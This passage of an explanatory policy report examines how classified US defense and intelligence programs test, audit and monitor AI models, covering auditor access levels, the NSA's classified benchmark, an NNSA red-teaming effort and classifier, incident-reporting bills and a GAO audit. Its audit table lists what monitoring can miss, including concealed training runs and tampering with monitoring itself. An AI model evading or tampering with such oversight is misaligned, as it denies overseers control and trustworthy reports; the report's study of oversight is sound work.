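| Records of live use | Air gap | The supplier |
| Skilled people | Clearances and need to know | Everyone, if the few experts can't get in |

Classification is only one of the limits on access to a model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes who typically gets what access to AI systems in general. A company's own teams have white-box access. Trusted outside auditors usually get a partial view, and regulators get a partial or full one. Academic researchers and users see only inputs and outputs (black-box access). Most people who want to examine a leading commercial model therefore lack its weights even when nothing about it is classified.

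### Who has the tools and who has the inputs

A supplier may have the tools to interpret and test a model but lack the classified inputs. Anthropic is in this position with Claude Gov, since it can't read the prompts. The claim that the agency has the inputs but lacks the tools is harder to defend.

The Department of Defense already tests new versions of Claude Gov on prompts that imitate real work. Civilian testers have also had generous access. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and experts from across government can take part.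 By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

But these evaluations look for dangers to national security, such as a model's ability to help a hacker. They don't measure how often a military tool mistakes a truck for a launcher. NIST's announcement doesn't mention weights or activations, and a tester can do a lot of testing on a model without safeguards without seeing inside it. The claim that agencies lack tools is therefore wrong about testing in general, but it may be right about interpretability.

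Congress has tried to strengthen testing inside the intelligence agencies. A law reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* requires their chief AI officer to set risk-based testing standards for common uses, including translation and object detection. The officer must also set standards for a secure computing environment where agencies can test models before acquiring them. The law applies only to the intelligence agencies, so it might not cover a tool that an army unit uses to spot launchers.

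Testing before purchase would also have missed that tool's main fault, which appeared when the unit moved to a farming district. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that such tests can't fully predict how a system will behave as its inputs and users change. They propose continuous monitoring, but note that the correct answers needed to check the system's output may arrive late or never.

### Four levels of audit

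The more certain an auditor has to be, the more she needs to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies that build the most capable models, with each level adding to the access given at the previous one.

| Level | What auditors see | What they can detect | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Inputs and outputs of several versions, with safety classifiers on or off; an overview of the safeguards | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
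| 2, moderate | Part of the internal workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; past incidents; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | All weights and activations; training data; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
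| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

A level 1 audit typically takes weeks and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Level 2 takes months and might cost $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. These are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

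Auditors who worked only at the supplier's offices would struggle to reach level 2 for a model on an air-gapped network. Level 2 requires them to confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs. For Claude Gov, they would have to query the classified copy or rely on the cloud provider's assurance that the models match. Level 3 gives auditors the authority to examine any area of concern, which conflicts with the need-to-know rule unless the agency grants an exception.

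An auditor can also reach a sound conclusion about the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness", and their examples include versions tuned for one customer and custom weights transferred to a customer's data center. An auditor who did a good audit of the public version of Claude would learn little about Claude Gov, which has different safeguards and users.

### What 300 clean tests prove

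Suppose the supplier of the launcher-spotting tool tries it on 300 public photographs of ordinary trucks, and the tool never mistakes one for a launcher. If the true false-alarm rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If the true false-alarm rate were 1 percent or higher, all 300 tests would come back clean less than one time in twenty. The supplier can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. Statisticians estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of clean tests, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 of them. A single false alarm among the original 300 would raise the limit from about 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

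The limit applies only to trucks like those in the photographs. Suppose a fifth of the vehicles the tool sees in service appear in classified infrared footage that looks nothing like the test set. The tests reveal nothing about that fifth, so the supplier can show only that the overall rate is below

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%.

The tool is very unlikely to be wrong every time on the infrared footage, but the public photographs can't rule it out, however many the supplier adds. Sixty tests without an error on the classified footage would reduce the upper limit on the error rate for that fifth from 100 percent to about 5 percent, and the overall limit to about 1.8 percent. (Each limit has 95 percent confidence, so the combined figure has somewhat less.) One cleared tester could run these tests in an afternoon without giving the supplier any of the footage.

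Testers can also easily overstate how independent the images are. If the 300 images came from ten drone flights, all the images from one flight might share the same weather, season and camera angle. In the worst case they would count as only ten tests, and the limit would rise to 26 percent. The calculation also doesn't cover an enemy who designs camouflage to fool the tool.

The tool's false-alarm rate in the farming district was 3 percent. If someone had tested it there on 300 independent images of ordinary vehicles, the chance of seeing no false alarms would have been about one in 9,000. Almost any tester with local footage would have found the problem, but even a much more skilled tester could have missed it without that footage.

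### Who could examine a model trained on secrets?

The Department of Defense's plan to train models on classified data, which MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026, would extend secrecy to the models' weights. According to The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026), the department would train copies of companies' models and remain the sole owner of the data. OpenAI and xAI were the likely suppliers. Company employees would see classified information only in rare cases and, according to The Decoder, would need clearances.

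The new weights might contain secrets, so the department would presumably classify them at least as highly as the training data. The supplier's researchers could keep studying the original model, but they would not see what the military training had changed. A few cleared employees would have to examine those changes inside the secure environment, using whatever software its security staff allowed. An inspector general could send her own experts, but they might need access to every compartment that had supplied data.

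The plan could also help the department's own testers. If the department holds the trained copies on its own machines, the testers could study the weights and activations directly, which they probably can't do with a model accessed through a company's cloud. They could also compare each copy with the original to see what the secret data changed. The reports don't establish whether the department would get this access or has people able to use it.

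Aalok Mehta directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. He thinks the department can keep the data off the public internet fairly easily. Like the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond, he worries more about leaks between offices. The department could reduce that risk by training a separate version for each compartment, but it would then have more models to test and fewer people eligible to test each one.

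Before training models on classified data, the department intends to test how accurate and effective they are when trained on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. That trial could show whether the training method works, but it would not establish an upper limit on the errors of a later model trained and used on classified images.

### The NSA's classified benchmark

In June 2026, President Trump gave the NSA a central part in testing the most capable commercial models. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower than some accounts of it. It tells the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director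 decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit. The NSA can assess a model without the company's agreement, and Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that companies can't opt out of the agency's oversight because the benchmarking itself is not voluntary. But the order doesn't compel a company to hand over an unreleased model, so the NSA would presumably have to wait until it could get the model some other way.

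Officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company could therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which tests it had passed or how the NSA scored them. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so even a thorough version would not show whether a model summarizes intelligence accurately or ranks targets sensibly.

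A secret benchmark prevents developers from training a model on its questions. Brundage and colleagues similarly want to protect audit criteria from gaming. However, outsiders can't tell whether the secret questions are any good. An agency could follow Kerckhoffs's principle by keeping the questions secret and publishing its general method.

The government has so far kept more than the questions secret. The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Later that month, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said "We want access to all the models" but did not say which companies were taking part (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

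The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would shut out some experienced testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the institute and the American center access to Anthropic's systems at several stages of development.

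#### A pause in public findings

The order also appears to have affected unclassified testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. The center was expected to keep testing internally. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) points out that the center's published research on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid them.

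Any complete pause was short, since NIST (2026) released the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, on July 17. The release doesn't show whether the center may still publish unwelcome findings about American models, including those the Department of Defense uses. The center has since become CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. Its findings could in principle be public, unlike the results of the NSA's benchmark.

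### When testers know the secrets

Sometimes a good test depends on classified knowledge. A private company can't easily judge whether its chatbot has given useful help to someone building a nuclear bomb, because the people who know may not be allowed to explain. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons, employs people with this knowledge.

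In April 2024, staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which means they tried to make the model misbehave. They worked in a Top Secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agency therefore had the model and the classified knowledge in the same place, which shows that secrecy does not always keep the two apart.

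After a year of this, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier to detect conversations about developing nuclear weapons. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish such conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic, which used the list to build the classifier.

Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA could not share its secrets and could not see the conversations of Anthropic's users. They settled on invented prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and they repeated the process to improve the classifier.

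The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that it passed 5.2 percent of the harmful conversations as benign. Since those misses were the only errors, the figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful. A set of 300 would then contain roughly 219 harmful prompts, 11 of them missed, and only 81 benign ones.

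By the same calculation as for the trucks, 81 clean results put the false-alarm rate below about 3.6 percent. That is a loose limit for a service on which nearly all conversations are harmless.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second program, which summarizes groups of related flagged conversations, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic called the live results good but gave no error rates for them.

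This test depended on the NNSA's classified knowledge, and the secrecy made it harder to carry out. Anthropic says that getting a security agency and a private company to work together was more difficult than the technical work. The classifier may also have a gap, because the list of warning signs the NNSA shared presumably omits any that are too secret to share. The classifier could miss a conversation that only a weapons designer would recognize as dangerous, and Anthropic would have no way to know. The NNSA could check for this by running classified prompts through a copy of the classifier on its own network.

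## What happens to reports of AI failures in classified programs?

Tests can't find every fault before a model enters service, so the engineers who maintain it also depend on users' reports. A report leads to a repair only if someone notices the failure, records it, classifies the record at a level that lets others read it, sends it upward, shares the lesson with other users, and gets the report to someone who can change the model. Reports go missing or arrive late in open organizations too, but secrecy adds obstacles at each of the six steps.

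### From a burned truck to a better model

Suppose the hypothetical launcher-spotting tool flags a farmer's truck, and a strike destroys it. The analyst may never notice the mistake. The video shows a long vehicle burning, which could be a launcher, and the follow-up report that identifies the truck is in an informant's compartment. If she can't read that report, she will probably count the strike as a success and trust the tool's next flag a little more.

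If someone does notice, the record has to include the tool's part in the strike. An engineer would want the video, the score the tool gave the truck, the alert threshold and the model version. A secure system that erases its exchanges after each session may have none of this. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would require the Department of Defense to set up logging and record retention before using AI to support lethal targeting.

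Next, someone has to classify the record. A document takes the classification of the most sensitive fact in it, so one sentence that draws on the informant puts the whole report in his compartment. The sentence an engineer needs might say only that the tool mistakes long covered loads for launchers. The 2009 executive order on classification requires writers to mark each portion separately, so another official could extract that sentence. Intelligence agencies often write a "tearline", a less sensitive version of a report for a wider audience, but someone has to think of that audience and find the time to write for it. If the flaw itself is Secret, other commands on the Secret network could still read about it, but most of the supplier's staff could not.

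A report sent up the chain inside a compartment reaches only the few people with access to that compartment, who may have no expertise in machine learning. If the report concerns a strike, they may also be responsible for that strike, and may prefer to retrain the analyst involved and close the matter.

Now suppose that six programs share the model. Each normally sees about two errors of a certain kind a month, and a faulty update doubles that to four. If the errors occur independently, a program would see four or more in about one month in seven even without the update, so no program has much reason to raise an alarm. But together the six see 24 errors instead of the usual 12, and chance alone would produce a total that high in only about one month in 680. An official who received only the monthly counts could spot the problem without learning what any of the programs did.

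To fix the model, the supplier needs examples of the fault as well as a count, but the real examples are Secret. For this fault, the unit could cover irrigation pipe with a tarpaulin, photograph it from a drone at a base in the United States, and send the supplier the pictures under a confidentiality agreement. The National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic used invented prompts for a similar reason. This works only when someone understands the fault well enough to reproduce it. If nobody knows why the tool flagged the truck, the original footage may be the only useful evidence, and a cleared engineer would have to view it where it is held.

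### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automated targeting went wrong during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is an American air-defense system whose computer tracks objects, classifies them as aircraft or missiles, and can launch interceptors automatically. In the early hours of March 23, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On April 2, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at and hit a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

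Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in May 2004. The Patriot's computer had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for such missiles covered the many types in use worldwide, and the British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault in the aircraft's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little contact with a headquarters that might have recognized the plane. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had trained to recognize generic threats rather than false alarms.

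US Central Command gave a brief account of the F/A-18 shootdown in December 2004. The next month, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, released an unclassified summary of a wider review. The summary counted nine engagements with ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have faced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The board found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust it, and it recommended giving them more control.

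Neither government published its full report at the time. The summaries omit the exact speeds and flight paths that made the computer classify an object as a missile. An enemy could have used those details to disguise a missile. But another country that operated Patriots could learn a lot from the summaries. It could adjust the criteria to local threats, check identification equipment before a flight, keep batteries in contact with headquarters, and train crews to expect false alarms. The manufacturer needed the classified details to rewrite the software, and as an established defense contractor it presumably had staff cleared to receive them.

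The science board reported that the identification equipment had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. This was the most troubling finding, and it had little to do with secrecy. People with full access had noticed, recorded and reported the failure, but fixing it never became anyone's priority.

The Tornado's loss also gave only limited warning of the second shootdown. The system misclassified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile rather than an anti-radiation missile, so tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have saved him. A general warning about false missiles might have helped, but the Army had only ten days between the shootdowns to draw that lesson.

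The Patriot followed programmed rules, so investigators could find the criterion that the Tornado met and recommend a narrower one. A neural network would be harder to investigate because it has no such criterion written down. Investigators would depend more on recorded inputs and on similar cases from other units, and secrecy rules can keep both from them. The public accounts took 14 to 21 months to appear. An AI company could replace a model several times in that period, and each replacement might have the same fault.

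### When confidentiality helps people learn

Aviation provides good evidence that withholding some information can improve reporting. In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

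The crash helped persuade the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up a national reporting system, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took over the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, then publish the reports in a database and send alerts about hazards. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

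The American armed services make a similar bargain with witnesses when they investigate crashes. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that their statements won't be used to discipline them, and the service uses those statements only to prevent further accidents. For serious crashes, a separate legal investigation gathers evidence that the service can release. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the Air Force to release confidential statements made to its safety investigators. The company that requested the statements made ejection equipment and wanted them for a lawsuit, so such confidentiality can also keep information from a supplier.

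In both systems, confidentiality protects the witness so that the facts can be shared. Classification usually restricts the facts, and it gives the witness no immunity, because a commander with access to the classified report can still use it to punish her. United's 1974 warning is closer to what happens in a compartmented program, since some pilots learned from the near miss but the warning never reached the crew who needed it.

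Confidential reporting makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the service acted on what witnesses told it. It would also be harder to run inside a small program. Removing a name protects one airline pilot among thousands, but if only twelve people have access to a compartment, their commander can probably guess who wrote the report. A central office that combined reports from many programs would protect witnesses better.

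### The proposed Defense Department program

In late May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed such an office for AI. Section 1501 of its draft, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create one program for the whole Department of Defense to collect reports of AI failures, look for patterns and follow up on repairs. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the program the first of its kind but says many details remain vague.

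An AI system would cause a reportable incident if it did any of the following:

- caused unintended harm to operations, safety or security
- operated outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degraded performance or reliability in real use or a realistic setting
- behaved in a way that could foreseeably have led to significant unintended harm

The last of these covers near misses, so it would apply if the launcher-spotting tool flagged a truck and an officer canceled the strike in time. The tool's rising false-alarm rate in the farming district might qualify as degraded performance, if someone measured it. The Patriot's identification failures in exercises would probably have counted too, if the system had met the bill's definition of AI. The program would also collect reports of vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could affect a mission, compromise a system or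 cause unintended behavior, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

The Secretary of Defense would choose one official to receive the reports and sort them by whether they needed a response from the whole department, a single program or a local unit. For reports in the most serious category, the official would have to require a written correction plan and confirm that the fixes were in place before the system continued to be used in operations. That would address the failure the science board found in the Patriot program, where people kept reporting a known problem without getting it fixed. But the official could avoid the requirement by putting a serious fault in a lower category.

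The draft requires "prompt reporting" but doesn't set a deadline or identify who in a unit must report. Troops, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected process. The department could not punish them for the report alone, through personnel action or their contracts. But the ban on retaliation names only the department, so it would not stop an AI company from firing an engineer who reported the company's model.

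#### Classified reports and the supplier

The draft would also require the Secretary to establish procedures to protect classified and proprietary information in the reports, but it leaves the content of those procedures to him. It does not specify whether special access programs would send their reports to the central official, or who would write a less sensitive version for other users. If the official lacked access to some programs, a shared fault could remain hidden for the same reason as in the six-program example.

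The bill comes closer to solving this problem than most secrecy rules, because it calls for timely access to logs and model information and for sharing lessons "as appropriate". But it doesn't require the official to tell the supplier about a fault, so a company in Anthropic's position would still depend on the department to pass the report on.

From 2027 through 2031, the defense committees would receive an annual report listing the number of incidents and vulnerabilities, the main trends and the corrective action taken. The report would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. A low number would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the models worked well, that nobody noticed their errors, or that the secret programs had reported separately. Legislators could learn more by comparing the number of incidents and vulnerabilities each part of the department reported with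 how much it used AI.

Section 1512 of the same draft makes the reporting program more urgent because it is meant to put AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It also requires a registry of each system's versions and performance, which could help the reporting official trace a fault to a particular update. The registry would cover platforms that serve several parts of the department, so it might omit a launcher-spotting tool that belonged to one program.

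#### What other bills would report

Gillibrand's June bill defines an incident differently, to include stolen weights, poisoned training data, foreign attempts to gain access, and previously undisclosed model behavior that poses a significant risk. These are mainly failures that a supplier or a security team would discover. An ordinary wrong answer that led to a bad strike would fit the House program better.

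In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed another bill, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering them. They would have to report worrying model behavior or a material vulnerability within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. Banks told Vincent that the bill would give the Pentagon the "visibility" it needs. But the information would go from the companies to the department, and a company that cannot observe a classified deployment would have little to report about it.

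#### Where the program stood in December 2026

The full House committee approved the defense bill by 44 votes to 12 in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). MeriTalk listed the AI incident program among the bill's technology provisions. The House passed the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The passed bill probably still includes the program, because the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a reference to section 2224b of the military code, the number the draft had assigned to the program.

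In the Senate, a July 14 vote to begin considering that chamber's own version failed, with 50 senators in favor and 46 against. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, attributes the Democrats' opposition in both chambers to the war with Iran, so these close votes are weak evidence of how much support AI reporting has. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's version. On December 3, The Washington Sun reported that Congress was weighing stricter controls on AI chips in the annual defense bill. The reporting program was therefore still a proposal at the start of December.

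The House committee's bill also contained requests about particular operations. In a copy on the legislative website Bill Sponsor, one section title refers to publishing an inspector general's findings about "certain targeting operations," and another refers to an investigation into civilian harm at Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Iran. Neither title mentions AI. A report on either case would help explain any role software played only if the investigators had asked about it and could recover the records.

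### Where a cleared employee can take a problem

An employee whose report leads to no action can take it outside her chain of command without breaking secrecy law, as long as she uses an approved channel and the recipient has permission to see the classified details. One such channel is the Defense Department inspector general's hotline, which accepts classified complaints over secure networks. Giving classified details to a journalist can be a crime even if they reveal serious wrongdoing.

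Different laws protect different groups of people, as the table shows.

| Person with a concern | Main recipients | Protection | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service member | Inspector general, chain of command or a member of Congress | Federal law bans reprisals | The member generally can't sue over a reprisal |
| Civilian defense employee outside the intelligence agencies | Inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals | An independent board and the courts can hear appeals | They generally won't second-guess a decision to revoke a clearance |
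| Intelligence agency employee or contractor | Inspector general, agency head or intelligence committees | The ban on reprisals covers clearances as well as jobs | The executive branch enforces it, with no general right to sue |
| Employee of another defense contractor or subcontractor | Inspector general, GAO, a member of Congress, the contract's overseers or company investigators | The employee can sue if a complaint to the inspector general brings no relief | The law excludes work connected with intelligence agencies |

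The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence employees and contractors a way to report an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a violation of law, to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. This process can fail even when the inspector general finds a complaint credible. In 2019, an intelligence official filed a complaint about President Trump's telephone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found it urgent and credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers concluded that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress obtained the complaint in late September, more than two weeks after the inspector general told the committees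 about it.

These laws suit reports of misconduct better than reports of poor performance. An analyst could report that officials had hidden a model's error rate from Congress. But if she only believed that 13 percent accuracy was too low for a targeting tool, officials might treat her complaint as a disagreement over policy. She would have a stronger case if she could show gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety. A reporting program like the one in section 1501 would help by letting her report a bad result without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

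The contractor law can protect an OpenAI engineer who reports a violation of law connected with a defense contract, even if her employer objects. But it may not protect her if she reports a use that crossed one of the company's red lines, because the government might have breached only its contract and not broken any law. If her concern came from work for an intelligence agency, she would have to rely on the separate intelligence law, which has weaker enforcement.

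None of these channels allows a cleared engineer to tell her uncleared colleagues what went wrong. She can take the problem to an inspector general or, if she follows the rules, to Congress, but she still can't describe the footage to the colleague who knows how to retrain the model.

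## How much of the oversight gap is caused by secrecy?

Secrecy rules can stop an engineer from describing Secret footage to a colleague. But when an inspector finds that nobody counted a tool's errors, the cause may be something other than secrecy, such as an unfilled job or a contract that didn't require the count.

To show that security requirements systematically degrade oversight, researchers would need to compare similar systems with and without secrecy and find that the secret ones are consistently worse on something measurable, such as whether anyone tracks the error rate. No published study appears to have done this for AI.

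Secret systems have to be compared with similar open ones because secret projects may differ from open ones in other ways. Suppose agencies plan monitoring for 90 percent of the systems they have in service but only 50 percent of their prototypes, whether or not the systems are secret. If 60 of 100 secret systems are prototypes, compared with 20 of 100 open ones, then 66 of the secret systems and 82 of the open ones will have monitoring planned. Someone who compared only these totals would wrongly attribute the 16-point gap to secrecy, when it is caused by the larger share of prototypes among the secret systems.

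Comparing the commercial version of Claude with Claude Gov, the government version, comes closest to isolating the effect of secrecy. Anthropic can detect some misuse of the commercial version but can't see how anyone uses Claude Gov. However, OpenAI says it runs its own safety stack on classified networks, so classification alone can't explain the difference.

### The October 2026 audit

The best public evidence on how the Department of Defense oversees its AI is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on October 14, 2026. GAO surveyed the five military services, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps on its own.

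GAO compared the projects with the department's policy. In May 2021, the deputy secretary of defense issued a memo with six "Responsible AI" tenets, which encourage oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven of the ten officials said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Six had identified risks in operational use. They did better on governance, where all ten had taken at least one step and nine had set up an oversight body or begun to.

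The department's central management of this work was in worse shape. By February 2026, the office that promotes the tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

GAO cautions that ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three answers of "don't know" would be compatible with a true share from about 7 to 65 percent. Answering "don't know" also doesn't mean that nobody will monitor the system. Some projects were at an early stage, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*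 (2026).

The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, before the Department of Defense signed its 2026 agreements to put commercial models on classified networks, so it can't show how well anyone oversees those models. All ten respondents worked for the department, so the survey also can't show whether a civilian agency would have given better answers.

### Which of these shortfalls could secrecy explain?

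Secrecy does not explain the council's lapse well. Officials told GAO that they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. The council had no charter setting out how often it should meet, and still lacked one when GAO published the audit.

The lapse in meetings cut officials off from each other's experience, much as a compartment would have. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Air Force officials building their own system of oversight had trouble finding out what other parts of the department were doing. Officials from four parts of the department said they had problems during the lapse that working together could have eased.

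Secrecy also explains little about the empty posts. Security clearances can slow hiring, but officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies because the office was restructuring. Hegseth had also frozen civilian hiring across the department in February 2025, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. The department was still working out which employees counted as AI workers. After GAO recommended a timeline for finishing that work, the department produced a plan in August 2024 to label its AI jobs by September 2026. It had given GAO no further information by September 2025.

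The same office was already behind in November 2024, when the Defense Department's inspector general found that it was overdue in producing its AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. Other officials were left unsure what the office was responsible for, and it was unclear how its work differed from that of the department's chief information officer.

The four projects without matching requirements may lack them because nobody had to follow the tenets. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Czyz told NPR. A project manager could ignore it without breaking a department instruction. The department's leaders have since made speed a higher priority. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

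Secrecy might well explain some of the uncertainty about monitoring. A developer whose system runs behind an air gap may receive no telemetry and not know who is monitoring the outputs. But the manager of a prototype might also not know who is monitoring it, because nobody has decided who will maintain it.

Two survey responses give more direct evidence. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment. This problem results from separating networks, but the department could fix it by approving and installing the software there, without declassifying anything. The Air Force reported that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A security clearance would not solve that problem, because the companies own the information.

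The audit could still understate the effect of secrecy, since the most restricted programs are the least likely to appear in a department-wide count. GAO (2022) found that an early Department of Defense inventory left out classified activities. The public version of that audit also omitted details that the department considered sensitive. Access has since improved, at least for auditors. For a separate audit published in April 2026, GAO used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to help choose its defense cases.

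### The testing office loses half its staff

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from about 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). He also ended its contractor support. An internal review had judged some of the office's work redundant, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

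The office's staff could already see classified programs, so the cuts reduced oversight capacity without any change in the secrecy rules. The armed services still test their own systems, and no public study has measured how the cuts affected AI testing. The department may not know either. GAO found that the department had no plan to review the effects of its civilian workforce reductions, according to Air Force Times.

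Secrecy probably makes cuts to testing staff more harmful. If an agency loses a tester who works on an unclassified medical model, a university or private laboratory can take over some of the work. Few outsiders can replace a tester who had access to a special access program, because few people are allowed to test its systems. Staffing and secrecy are therefore not entirely separate causes of the oversight gap.

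### The same problems in civilian agencies

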